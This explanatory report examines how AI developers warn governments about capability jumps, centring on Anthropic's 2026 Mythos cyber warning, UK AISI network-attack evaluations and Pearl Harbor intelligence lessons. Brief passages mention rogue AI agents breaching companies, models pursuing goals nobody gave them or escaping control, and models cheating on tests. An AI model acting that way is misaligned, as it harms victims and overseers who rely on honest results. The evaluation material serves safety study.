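# How AI developers should warn governments about sudden capability jumps

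## What is a capability warning, and where can it fail?

A capability warning is a message to a government that an AI model can do, or will soon be able to do, something with serious consequences for security or safety. The sender is usually the company that built the model. The warning might be that the model can break into computer networks, help a novice make a biological weapon, or escape human control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the US government such a warning in 2026 about its model Mythos. Capability warnings have little history, so anyone studying how they fail has to draw on older fields, especially the study of how intelligence services warn of military attack.

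Developers usually issue a warning because of a capability jump, which is a rise in what AI models can do that is larger or earlier than the recipient had planned for. Even if a company's researchers had expected a result for a year, it is still a jump for a ministry that planned around last year's models.

A forecast is a claim about what AI in general will do by some date, and anyone with a trend line can make one. A capability warning is based on evidence about particular models, and only the developer has most of that evidence. The distinction is less clear when a developer warns that a model will "soon" be able to do something, because that is also a prediction, though one based on private data.

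An incident report concerns something harmful or unintended that has already happened. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. A notice about those breaches is an incident report, while a test result showing that an unreleased model could carry out worse ones belongs in a capability warning. One event can call for both, but a capability warning may give its recipient time to prevent damage rather than contain it afterwards.

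A capability warning goes to people with the authority to act, and it can contain details that would be dangerous to publish. It differs from a public safety announcement, such as a blog post released with a new model, which goes to everyone, including attackers and investors.

### How fast capabilities rise

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on each task six times, then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon indicates how hard a task the model can manage,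 and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November 2026. The length of software task that leading models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), compared with roughly every four months in METR's original chart. If models can complete tasks of length h today and this trend continues, they will be able to complete tasks of length h × 2^(t/3.6) after t months, which is about three times as long after half a year and ten times as long after a year.

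By that arithmetic, capabilities jump even without a break in the trend. From 2019 through 2025, horizons grew somewhat less than fourfold each year. An official who planned for the old pace would be wrong by a factor of more than two within a year if the new pace held.

Specialists make the same mistake. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisited her January 14 forecast. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data alone could not rule out that almost nothing had changed.

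METR's estimate of the trend in time horizons is more robust than its estimate of any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's numbers to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a problem for developers because a warning usually concerns one model.

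The trend also doesn't describe all work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgment, and that its staff found none of the results useful. Faisal reports a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, who compared METR's trend with company data on real assignments and found that at an 80% success rate the trend overstated the horizon by a factor of 33 at Google and 41 at OpenAI. An official should therefore not read the chart as a measure of general competence. But hacking is close to the kind of task where progress has been fastest, because a break-in either works or it doesn't.

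### Why the developer knows first

The developer trains the model, tests it during training, and often has its own staff use it months before release. Outsiders see what the developer shares. Public measurements can lag far behind what the developer knows. METR, for example, publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, needs at least one or two weeks to produce it, and skips some releases. In May 2026 it had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

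Giving outside assessors access to a company's internal data helps only partly. In November 2026, METR, with access to internal data, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted part of the published evidence. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) A government official reading the public version therefore has to take some of the conclusion on trust.

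An unreleased model can do harm through staff who misuse it or AI agents that pursue goals nobody gave them. METR's essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* therefore asks developers to publish policies for disclosing dangerous capabilities, even in models they have not released. It acknowledges that openness sometimes reduces security.

Because the developer learns of a new capability first, it can give governments lead time, the interval between a warning and the moment the capability can do harm. The developer knows what the model did in a test, but it seldom knows how many hospitals run the vulnerable software or which foreign intelligence services are looking for such a tool. Governments are better placed to know both.

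### Who receives the warning

Five public bodies matter most:

- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests advanced models from within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- The NSA, the National Security Agency, is the US service for electronic espionage and codebreaking, and it also protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps US civilian agencies and the operators of power, water and other essential systems defend themselves.
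- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests advanced models for the British government.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

In the United States, CAISI is industry's primary point of contact with the government for testing, and it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses another name for the centre. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on renegotiated terms,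 and that the agreements allow government evaluations both before and after release.

A developer could also warn other parts of government. The NSA has a key role in the voluntary testing programme and wants access to every model, though its deputy director would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). The White House finalised the programme's framework in August without releasing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By November, CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Reporting laws only partly settle whom to tell and what to tell them, so a developer also has to work out who in Washington has the authority to make decisions.

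### Five steps from test result to decision

Every warning passes through five steps: detecting the capability, judging what it means, telling someone, being believed, and leading to a decision.

In an invented example, a company sets an unreleased model to attack a copy of the control software that many water utilities use. The model takes over the controller in 7 of 20 attempts. Its predecessor never succeeded, so the company has detected a capability jump. Engineers check that nobody left a password in the test environment, and a specialist confirms that working utilities run the same version of the software, so the result is relevant outside the laboratory. The company's head of security calls CAISI the next morning and sends the test records. CAISI's staff repeat the experiment, get 6 successes in 20, and accept the result. CISA then helps the utilities install a fix, and the company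 holds the model back until most of them have installed it.

The warning could have failed at any of five steps. The company might never have run that test, or might have dismissed the seven successes as a fluke. Its lawyers might have held back the result. Officials might have mistaken the call for a sales pitch, or everyone might have agreed that the danger was real while each agency waited for another to act. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). At 80% per step, that falls to about a third. Real steps are not independent, since a sloppy test also makes a warning harder to believe, but a developer that perfects its testing and neglects the other steps has not done enough.

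Tests can understate or overstate what a model can do. METR first tries different sets of tools around a model, because a poor set-up can hide its abilities. It then checks whether the model cheated, which would make it look more capable than it is. Tests can also lack enough hard tasks to measure a very capable model. By May 2026, METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had.

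Judging whether a model can carry out a particular attack takes more than reading its headline score. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A low success rate may not be reassuring either, because a break-in method that works once in twenty attempts is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed.

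Reporting a test result to a government is harder than it sounds, because the person who ran the test rarely has permission to do it. The warning first has to get past managers and lawyers, at a company that is trying to meet a launch date.

The recipient of a warning may not believe it even when the evidence is good. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* is a mathematical study of two rival AI companies. In the model, a warning does not lead to joint action if the recipient suspects the sender of exaggerating the risk. The study is about competitors, but a government official has at least as much reason to wonder what a company gains by calling its own product dangerously powerful.

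The Oman Observer opinion article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* blames failures at the decision stage on the habit of discounting evidence because action before certainty looks costly or alarmist. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that nobody in government is clearly responsible for responding to particular kinds of AI threat, so defenders may get too little time to prepare. That problem is probably easier to fix. Choosing to wait after weighing a warning counts as a decision, but leaving the message unread in a shared inbox does not.

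### Judging a warning

Intelligence analysts distinguish strategic from tactical warning. Strategic warning is notice that a kind of danger is growing, such as that models will probably be able to attack industrial control systems within a year. Tactical warning is notice of a specific event, place or time, such as that a particular model can break a particular controller and the company plans to release it on the 14th. A government can train staff and pay for repairs based on strategic warning, but it can hardly send a utility a software fix without tactical warning.

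Either kind of warning can turn out right or wrong. A hit is a warning of a danger that was really there, a miss is a danger that came without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning of a danger that was not there or did not come. These labels can be hard to apply. If the water utilities install the fix and no attack follows, an outsider may call the warning a false alarm even though the danger was real and the warning helped prevent an attack. For a capability warning, it is better to check whether the model could do what the developer said it could, which testers can establish without waiting for a disaster.

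Accuracy alone does not make a warning useful. Three further tests apply.

Is it credible? The recipient should have good grounds to believe it, preferably grounds that do not depend on liking or trusting the company.

A timely warning must give defenders more time than they need to respond. If the utilities need four months to install a fix and the model comes out in two, the warning is late, even if the company gave it promptly. The developer's release date may also be the wrong deadline, because with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a rival could reach the same capability before the four months are up.

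The response to a warning should be proportionate to both the likelihood and the size of the harm. Ignoring a sound warning would be disproportionate, and so would shutting down a useful model over a flaw that the utilities could have fixed in an afternoon.

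## What happened when Anthropic warned the US government about Mythos?

The public learned about Mythos by accident. On March 26, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of the model among close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly accessible data store. In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted that models like it would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. The company planned to give the model first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own software. It blamed human error for the leak and confirmed that it was testing the model.

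This was an awkward start for a warning about computer security. Within a week Anthropic had also leaked the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026).

On March 29, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Axios named no sources and quoted nothing from the briefings, so the wording of the warnings is unknown. Their start date is also unclear. In *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026), Nolan wrote on April 10 that the warnings had begun at least a month earlier, which would be before the leak. But she attributed this to Axios, whose March 29 article gives no start date.

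### The public warning and its evidence

Anthropic made its case publicly on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a version of the model called Mythos Preview. The company claimed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker misuse a program. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also predicted that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

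The claim about what the model could already do came with evidence that outsiders could inspect. Anthropic described three findings in detail, all of which the software's maintainers had fixed by then:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it;
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem;
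- several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that the model had linked together to take complete control of a machine.

For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document's contents from the hash, but once a fix exists, Anthropic can release the document and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed since April. The hashes kept the details from attackers, but on April 7 officials also had to take most of the "thousands" of flaws on trust.

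There was much less evidence for the forecast. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, said that other companies would have similar systems within a few months and that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would match them a year to a year and a half after that (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up sooner at finding bugs, in about six months. A government planning its defences would need to know which estimate was more accurate.

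Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and a public report within 90 days.

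The company also said on the record that it had warned the government before the announcement. It told Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, that it had briefed senior officials on what the model could do in attack and defence. It said it had briefed agencies including CISA and CAISI and had offered to help the government evaluate the model. An unnamed source gave Reuters a matching account, which appears in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). What Anthropic told the agencies is not public.

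### Alarm in Washington

The government's financial officials moved fastest. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest US banks at the Treasury to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) listed the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among the attendees. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, then confirmed the meeting on television.

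Hassett added that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic mentioned no such agreement in its announcement. It said any wider release would depend on progress on safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs.

A week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies about the safety of AI models and how to respond to attacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relied on a CNBC report. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes an April call, which may have been a separate conversation, on which Vance worried that such models could disrupt small-town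 banks, hospitals and water plants. Its sources said a White House briefing had helped to alarm him. This was a change for an administration that had promised to keep out of AI companies' way, and some officials thought it was an overreaction.

The White House put Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in charge of the response. Officials speaking anonymously told Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system (*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, 2026). Unnamed sources told Axios that Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved (*Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). Officials spent part of the spring drafting an executive order on AI, which President Trump postponed in May and signed on June 2.

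Anthropic wanted to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected over security and a shortage of computing power, according to an anonymous official cited in The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In a statement in Axios's *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic denied that it lacked computing power and described its talks with the government as collaborative. The security concern had some basis, because unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos in April through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*.

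### Why did CISA wait until June?

CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, had an obvious use for a model that finds flaws. But it did not have access to Mythos, according to two unnamed sources cited in Axios's April 21 report, *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. The NSA was using the model, and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

Anthropic says it briefed CISA before April 7, so the agency knew about the danger. But CISA did not have access to Mythos, so it could not use the model to look for flaws in government networks before attackers found them, or to check for itself how worried utilities should be.

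CISA received full access around June 10, about nine weeks after the public announcement. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 17 that the agency had gained access about a week earlier and that the White House had still not given it clear guidance on using the model. Other agencies also lacked clear guidance, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). By early July CISA was running the model on federal code, according to Reuters' sources cited in *CISA Deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026).

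Nobody has explained the delay on the record. Spokespeople for CISA and Anthropic declined to comment in April, and it isn't clear whether the agency asked for the model, whether Anthropic left it off the list or whether the White House caused the delay. The agency was weak at the time. Axios reported in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that it had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and never replaced its chief AI officer, who left that year. Its acting director told Congress in April that its resources were more limited than he would like.

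Politics may have mattered too. An unnamed source told Axios that Trump links CISA with its former director Chris Krebs, who had called the 2020 election secure. Another said companies no longer knew who at the agency to share threat information with. If so, Anthropic could have warned the right agency without reaching anyone with the power to do much about it.

### What outside testers found

The most detailed independent test came from UK AISI, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute began with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

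These exercises test single skills, but a real intrusion requires dozens of steps in the right order, so UK AISI had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

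With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). UK AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens of text (a token is roughly a word). The model was still improving as it approached the cap, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

The test was also easier than a real attack because no defenders were watching the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also gave it access to the network and told it to attack. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it was inside, but that it was not yet clear whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers and never properly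 attempted the industrial part.

In May, about a month after that failure, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The institute had estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber task AI could handle was doubling every eight months, and in February it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though it was too early to tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

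Mythos Preview stood out less on short tasks. It completed more than 85% of one set of easier exercises, but GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did about as well, as UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in sustaining a long attack.

UK AISI's simulations could not confirm Anthropic's count of flaws in real software, and the evidence on that came from the companies using the model. A month into Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of the most serious kinds in important software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 problems in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Both figures appear in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert: Anthropic's dire warnings about its own AI are pure hype* (2026), in which an Anthropic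 spokeswoman cited the company's update in reply to a critic.

The Firefox number is probably the better evidence, because Mozilla's engineers changed their own product in response to what the model found. Many of the 10,000 flaws found may still be unfixed. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the hard part was now verifying, disclosing and fixing so many of them. *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one security veteran argued in April that fixing flaws had been the real problem all along.

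### Was the warning marketing?

Some people, including some near the top of government, immediately suspected that Anthropic was advertising, since calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. David Sacks, who had been the White House's lead adviser on AI, asked on his podcast whether the warning was part of Anthropic's "Chicken Little routine". He then gave the company credit and called this warning "more on the real side", because a model that gets better at writing code should also get better at finding mistakes in it. According to Ramkumar and colleagues, he later complained that people were treating Mythos as an existential threat, which he thought it wasn't as long as everyone used such tools to improve their defences.

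Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 11, 2026), he reported that the model had found one vulnerability in curl. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and that the model was, at best, slightly better than earlier tools. His assessment is useful evidence because he knows the code, but it covers a single program that other tools had already searched, and he never received the direct access to the model that he had signed up for.

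Bruce Schneier and David Lie made the most careful criticism, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They argued that Anthropic had published a "highlight reel" from which nobody could work out how good the model was. Anthropic had disclosed that security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its severity rating 89% of the time, but not how often the unfiltered model reported flaws that did not exist. Schneier and Lie did not accuse Anthropic of lying, and they took its decision to hold back the model as a sign of seriousness.

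An invented example shows why they cared about false positives. Suppose one model reports 1,000 flaws, of which 900 are real, and another reports 1,000, of which 100 are real. Either could supply three spectacular examples for an announcement, but anyone using the second model would need experts to sort through 900 mistakes, which makes it much less useful to a novice attacker. Schneier and Lie noted that similar models that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code.

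UK AISI's test partly addresses Schneier and Lie's criticism, because the institute reported that seven of ten attempts on the network failed. Mozilla's 271 fixes also make it hard to believe that the published examples were flukes. But neither result gives the false-alarm rate that Schneier and Lie asked for, and they were right that Anthropic could have published more figures without helping an attacker.

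Other critics accepted the danger but denied that Mythos was special. Researchers at the security company AISLE showed that small, free models could spot several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized when given the specific code that contained them. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another AI security company, replied in Nolan's article that the hard part is finding a weak point among millions of lines of code and proving that an attack on it works. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security thought that smaller models might match Mythos if used by someone with more skill and better tools.

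AISLE's finding undermines Anthropic's claim to be far ahead, but it gives governments no reason to relax. If anyone can already download a model that does much of what Mythos does, defenders have less time than Anthropic suggested, and keeping Mythos private protects them less.

An unnamed participant in Project Glasswing also criticized Anthropic, telling the Washington Examiner in July that some of the company's public statements were exaggerated and that nobody could simply order the model to hack into critical systems. This is close to the view of UK AISI, which could confirm attacks only on weak networks that the model had already entered. Anthropic itself attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill with code, so the participant's other remark, that Mythos was just a better coding model, is a weak objection.

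### The dispute with the Pentagon

When Anthropic warned the government about Mythos, the two were also fighting in court. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use them for any lawful purpose. In February, Trump announced that the government would stop doing business with Anthropic. Boak and O'Brien reported that Hegseth moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that treats a supplier as a security danger and that no US company had received before.

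In March a federal judge blocked Trump's order to all agencies. In the same week that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. The courts later disagreed about the merits, according to a November account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a California court ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation.

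There are signs that the Pentagon quarrel made officials less willing to listen. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had to help reopen communication with Anthropic, which suggests that ordinary contact had broken down. She and Bessent met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on April 17, ten days after the announcement. Both sides tried to keep the quarrel out of the discussion, according to sources cited in Axios's *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). One US official told Axios that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", which suggests that the official saw the warning as a negotiating tactic.

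There is stronger evidence that the feud did not stop the warning from getting through. The Treasury acted on April 7 and then sought its own access to the model. The NSA, which is part of the department that had labelled Anthropic a risk, was using Mythos by April 21. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence at the bank meeting showed that the concern had nothing to do with the feud. Officials who wanted the model also had a reason to end the feud, and the Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) argued that Mythos had made it more damaging.

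The dispute probably lost Anthropic some trust and slowed its dealings with the White House. But it is a poor explanation for CISA's long wait, because an arm of the Pentagon got the model before CISA did.

### Was it credible, timely and proportionate?

The warning was credible about what Mythos could do. Anyone could examine the three repaired flaws, UK AISI published its results, and Sacks conceded the point under his own name, so this conclusion doesn't depend on anonymous sources. Axios reported that Anthropic also privately predicted that large attacks had become much more likely in 2026. No test of a model can establish that, because it also depends on who gets such a model and what they want to do with it. Officials who believed the prediction were relying on Anthropic's judgement.

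There is firm evidence that Anthropic spoke to the government before April 7 and kept the model from the public after that. How much earlier it spoke, and to whom, rests on unnamed sources. By early May OpenAI had previewed a model with similar abilities, also to a limited group, so the United States had about a month in which only one company was known to have such a system. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) quotes Sacks as expecting other models, including Chinese ones, to have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months. The warning was early enough to be useful, but the government lost much of the benefit. If Sacks and Stamos were roughly right, the nine weeks before CISA received the model used up about a third of the time available.

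It is harder to judge whether the government's response was proportionate. Calling in the banks was quick and easy, it restricted nobody, and Hassett confirmed it openly. Opposing access for 70 more organisations was more harmful, because they would have used the model to find their own flaws. It could still have been the right decision if Anthropic couldn't keep intruders out, but the public knows the White House's reasons only through an anonymous official. In June the Commerce Department went further and restricted Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic also helped keep defenders uninformed, since its confidentiality rules at first limited what Glasswing partners could tell others. It later relaxed them so that partners could share their findings with other companies, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*.

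## How do real signals get lost in noise?

Anthropic's warning about Mythos concerned a single model, and anyone could check three of the flaws the model had found. Most warnings start from messier evidence. Intelligence scholars divide such evidence into signals, which point to a particular danger, and noise, which is irrelevant, ambiguous or misleading and distracts from them. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter borrowed these terms from information theory to explain the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

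### Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Wohlstetter tried to explain how the attack could surprise a government that knew so much about Japan. American codebreakers could read the messages between Tokyo and its main embassies, as well as some of the codes that Japanese agents used in American ports. The navy followed Japanese ships by studying their radio traffic patterns. The US embassy in Tokyo, British intelligence and American newspaper correspondents supplied more information. In a passage that appears in *The Intractability of Strategic Surprise* (1996), she concluded that the United States had never before had "so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy".

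Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, several offices held pieces of the evidence, but nobody put them all together. Codebreakers in Washington translated 50 to 75 Japanese messages a day. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, wrote in a 1991 article republished by HistoryNet that officers took the most important ones to the president and a handful of others, then collected and burned them. To protect this source, Washington did not normally send the messages to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet in Hawaii. The navy's radio analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines mailed their daily reports to Washington, where they arrived about two weeks later, according to *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 2013), a history published by the NSA.

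Much of the evidence pointed away from Hawaii. Between August 1 and December 6, the codebreakers solved 59 Japanese messages about ship movements in the Philippines, 23 about the Panama Canal and only 20 about Pearl Harbor, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. Other signs suggested that Japan would advance southward or into Siberia. Earlier alerts had been false alarms. On November 27 the army's chief of staff warned General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, that hostile action was possible at any moment. Short replied that he had alerted his command to prevent sabotage, and the chief of staff never told him this was not enough.

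On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, two radar operators in Hawaii detected at least 50 aircraft 137 miles away. They checked their equipment, found no faults and reported the contact. Headquarters told them the planes were friendly B-17 bombers, according to War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*.

These clues look obvious now because everyone knows what happened next. Wohlstetter wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", a remark that also appears in the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight*. In October 1941, for example, American officials learned that the Japanese had divided Pearl Harbor into five areas so that their consulate could report more precisely where each ship lay. A modern reader sees a plan for bombing. Officials at the time thought that Japanese intelligence was being thorough or wanted to shorten its messages, and nobody told Kimmel.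 Judging them fairly would require counting all the other messages that looked just as sinister and led to nothing.

### Did anyone collect the decisive evidence?

Wohlstetter blamed the surprise at Pearl Harbor on "a plethora of irrelevant" materials, not a lack of relevant ones. Kahn disagreed, arguing that there had been no true signals to find. Japan never told its ambassadors about the plan and never radioed a message that named Pearl Harbor as the target. The attacking fleet kept radio silence. American codebreakers could read Japan's main diplomatic system, but they understood only 10 to 15% of each message in JN-25, the main naval code. Better sorting would not have helped analysts find the plan, because it was not in the messages they could read.

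The reviewer in The New York Review of Books also called Pearl Harbor a failure of intelligence collection. To predict the attack, the United States would have needed spies in Japanese government offices, regular reconnaissance flights over the Japanese fleet, or far more listening posts and codebreakers, and would have had to start years earlier.

Parker's research complicates this objection. Between early September and December 4, the US Navy intercepted 26,581 Japanese naval messages in codes it was not reading at the time. When codebreakers decrypted the surviving messages in 1945 and 1946, they learned that the carriers had practised firing torpedoes at anchored warships, rehearsed refuelling at sea and arranged to carry extra fuel oil on deck. A fleet preparing this way is probably planning a distant attack on ships in harbour. Parker blames the delay on the US Navy's shortage of staff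 and its decision to put most of its codebreakers on diplomatic messages.

The navy had therefore collected important evidence that it could not read. This weakens Kahn's objection without supporting Wohlstetter's explanation, because irrelevant messages cannot distract anyone from a message that nobody can read. Parker also picked out the revealing messages after the war, when he knew what to look for. Kahn had already dismissed an early version of Parker's argument as hindsight.

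Wohlstetter and Kahn disagree less than they seem to. Wohlstetter accepted that the United States lacked tactical warning, meaning the date of the attack and a precise list of targets. It did have strategic warning. Washington alerted its Pacific commanders on November 24, 27 and 29, and by then senior officers knew war was imminent. Noise helps explain why so few of them thought seriously about Hawaii. But Kahn is probably right that even an excellent analyst could not have told Kimmel to expect carriers on Sunday morning.

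Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* supports Kahn's side with a wider comparison. Dahl examined successes, which most studies of surprise neglect, as well as failures. He concluded that precise tactical intelligence mattered more than imagination or better analysis, and that decision-makers had to be receptive to it. According to a review from Air University Press, he thought both the intelligence and the receptivity had been missing before Pearl Harbor.

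AI developers can overlook a warning sign in their results or fail to run the test that would have revealed it, and the remedies differ. If a worrying result is buried among hundreds of dull ones, the company needs better analysts. If nobody tested the model on industrial control systems, rereading its coding scores won't help. A company that runs thousands of tests but has no time to read the transcripts is in much the same position as the navy was with its 26,581 messages.

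### The scattered signals of 2001

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies had relevant evidence, but different people held different parts of it. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter in the 9/11 Commission's official report, describes how vague, frightening threat reports went to the top of government while specific cases stayed with the officials working on them, and the two were never connected.

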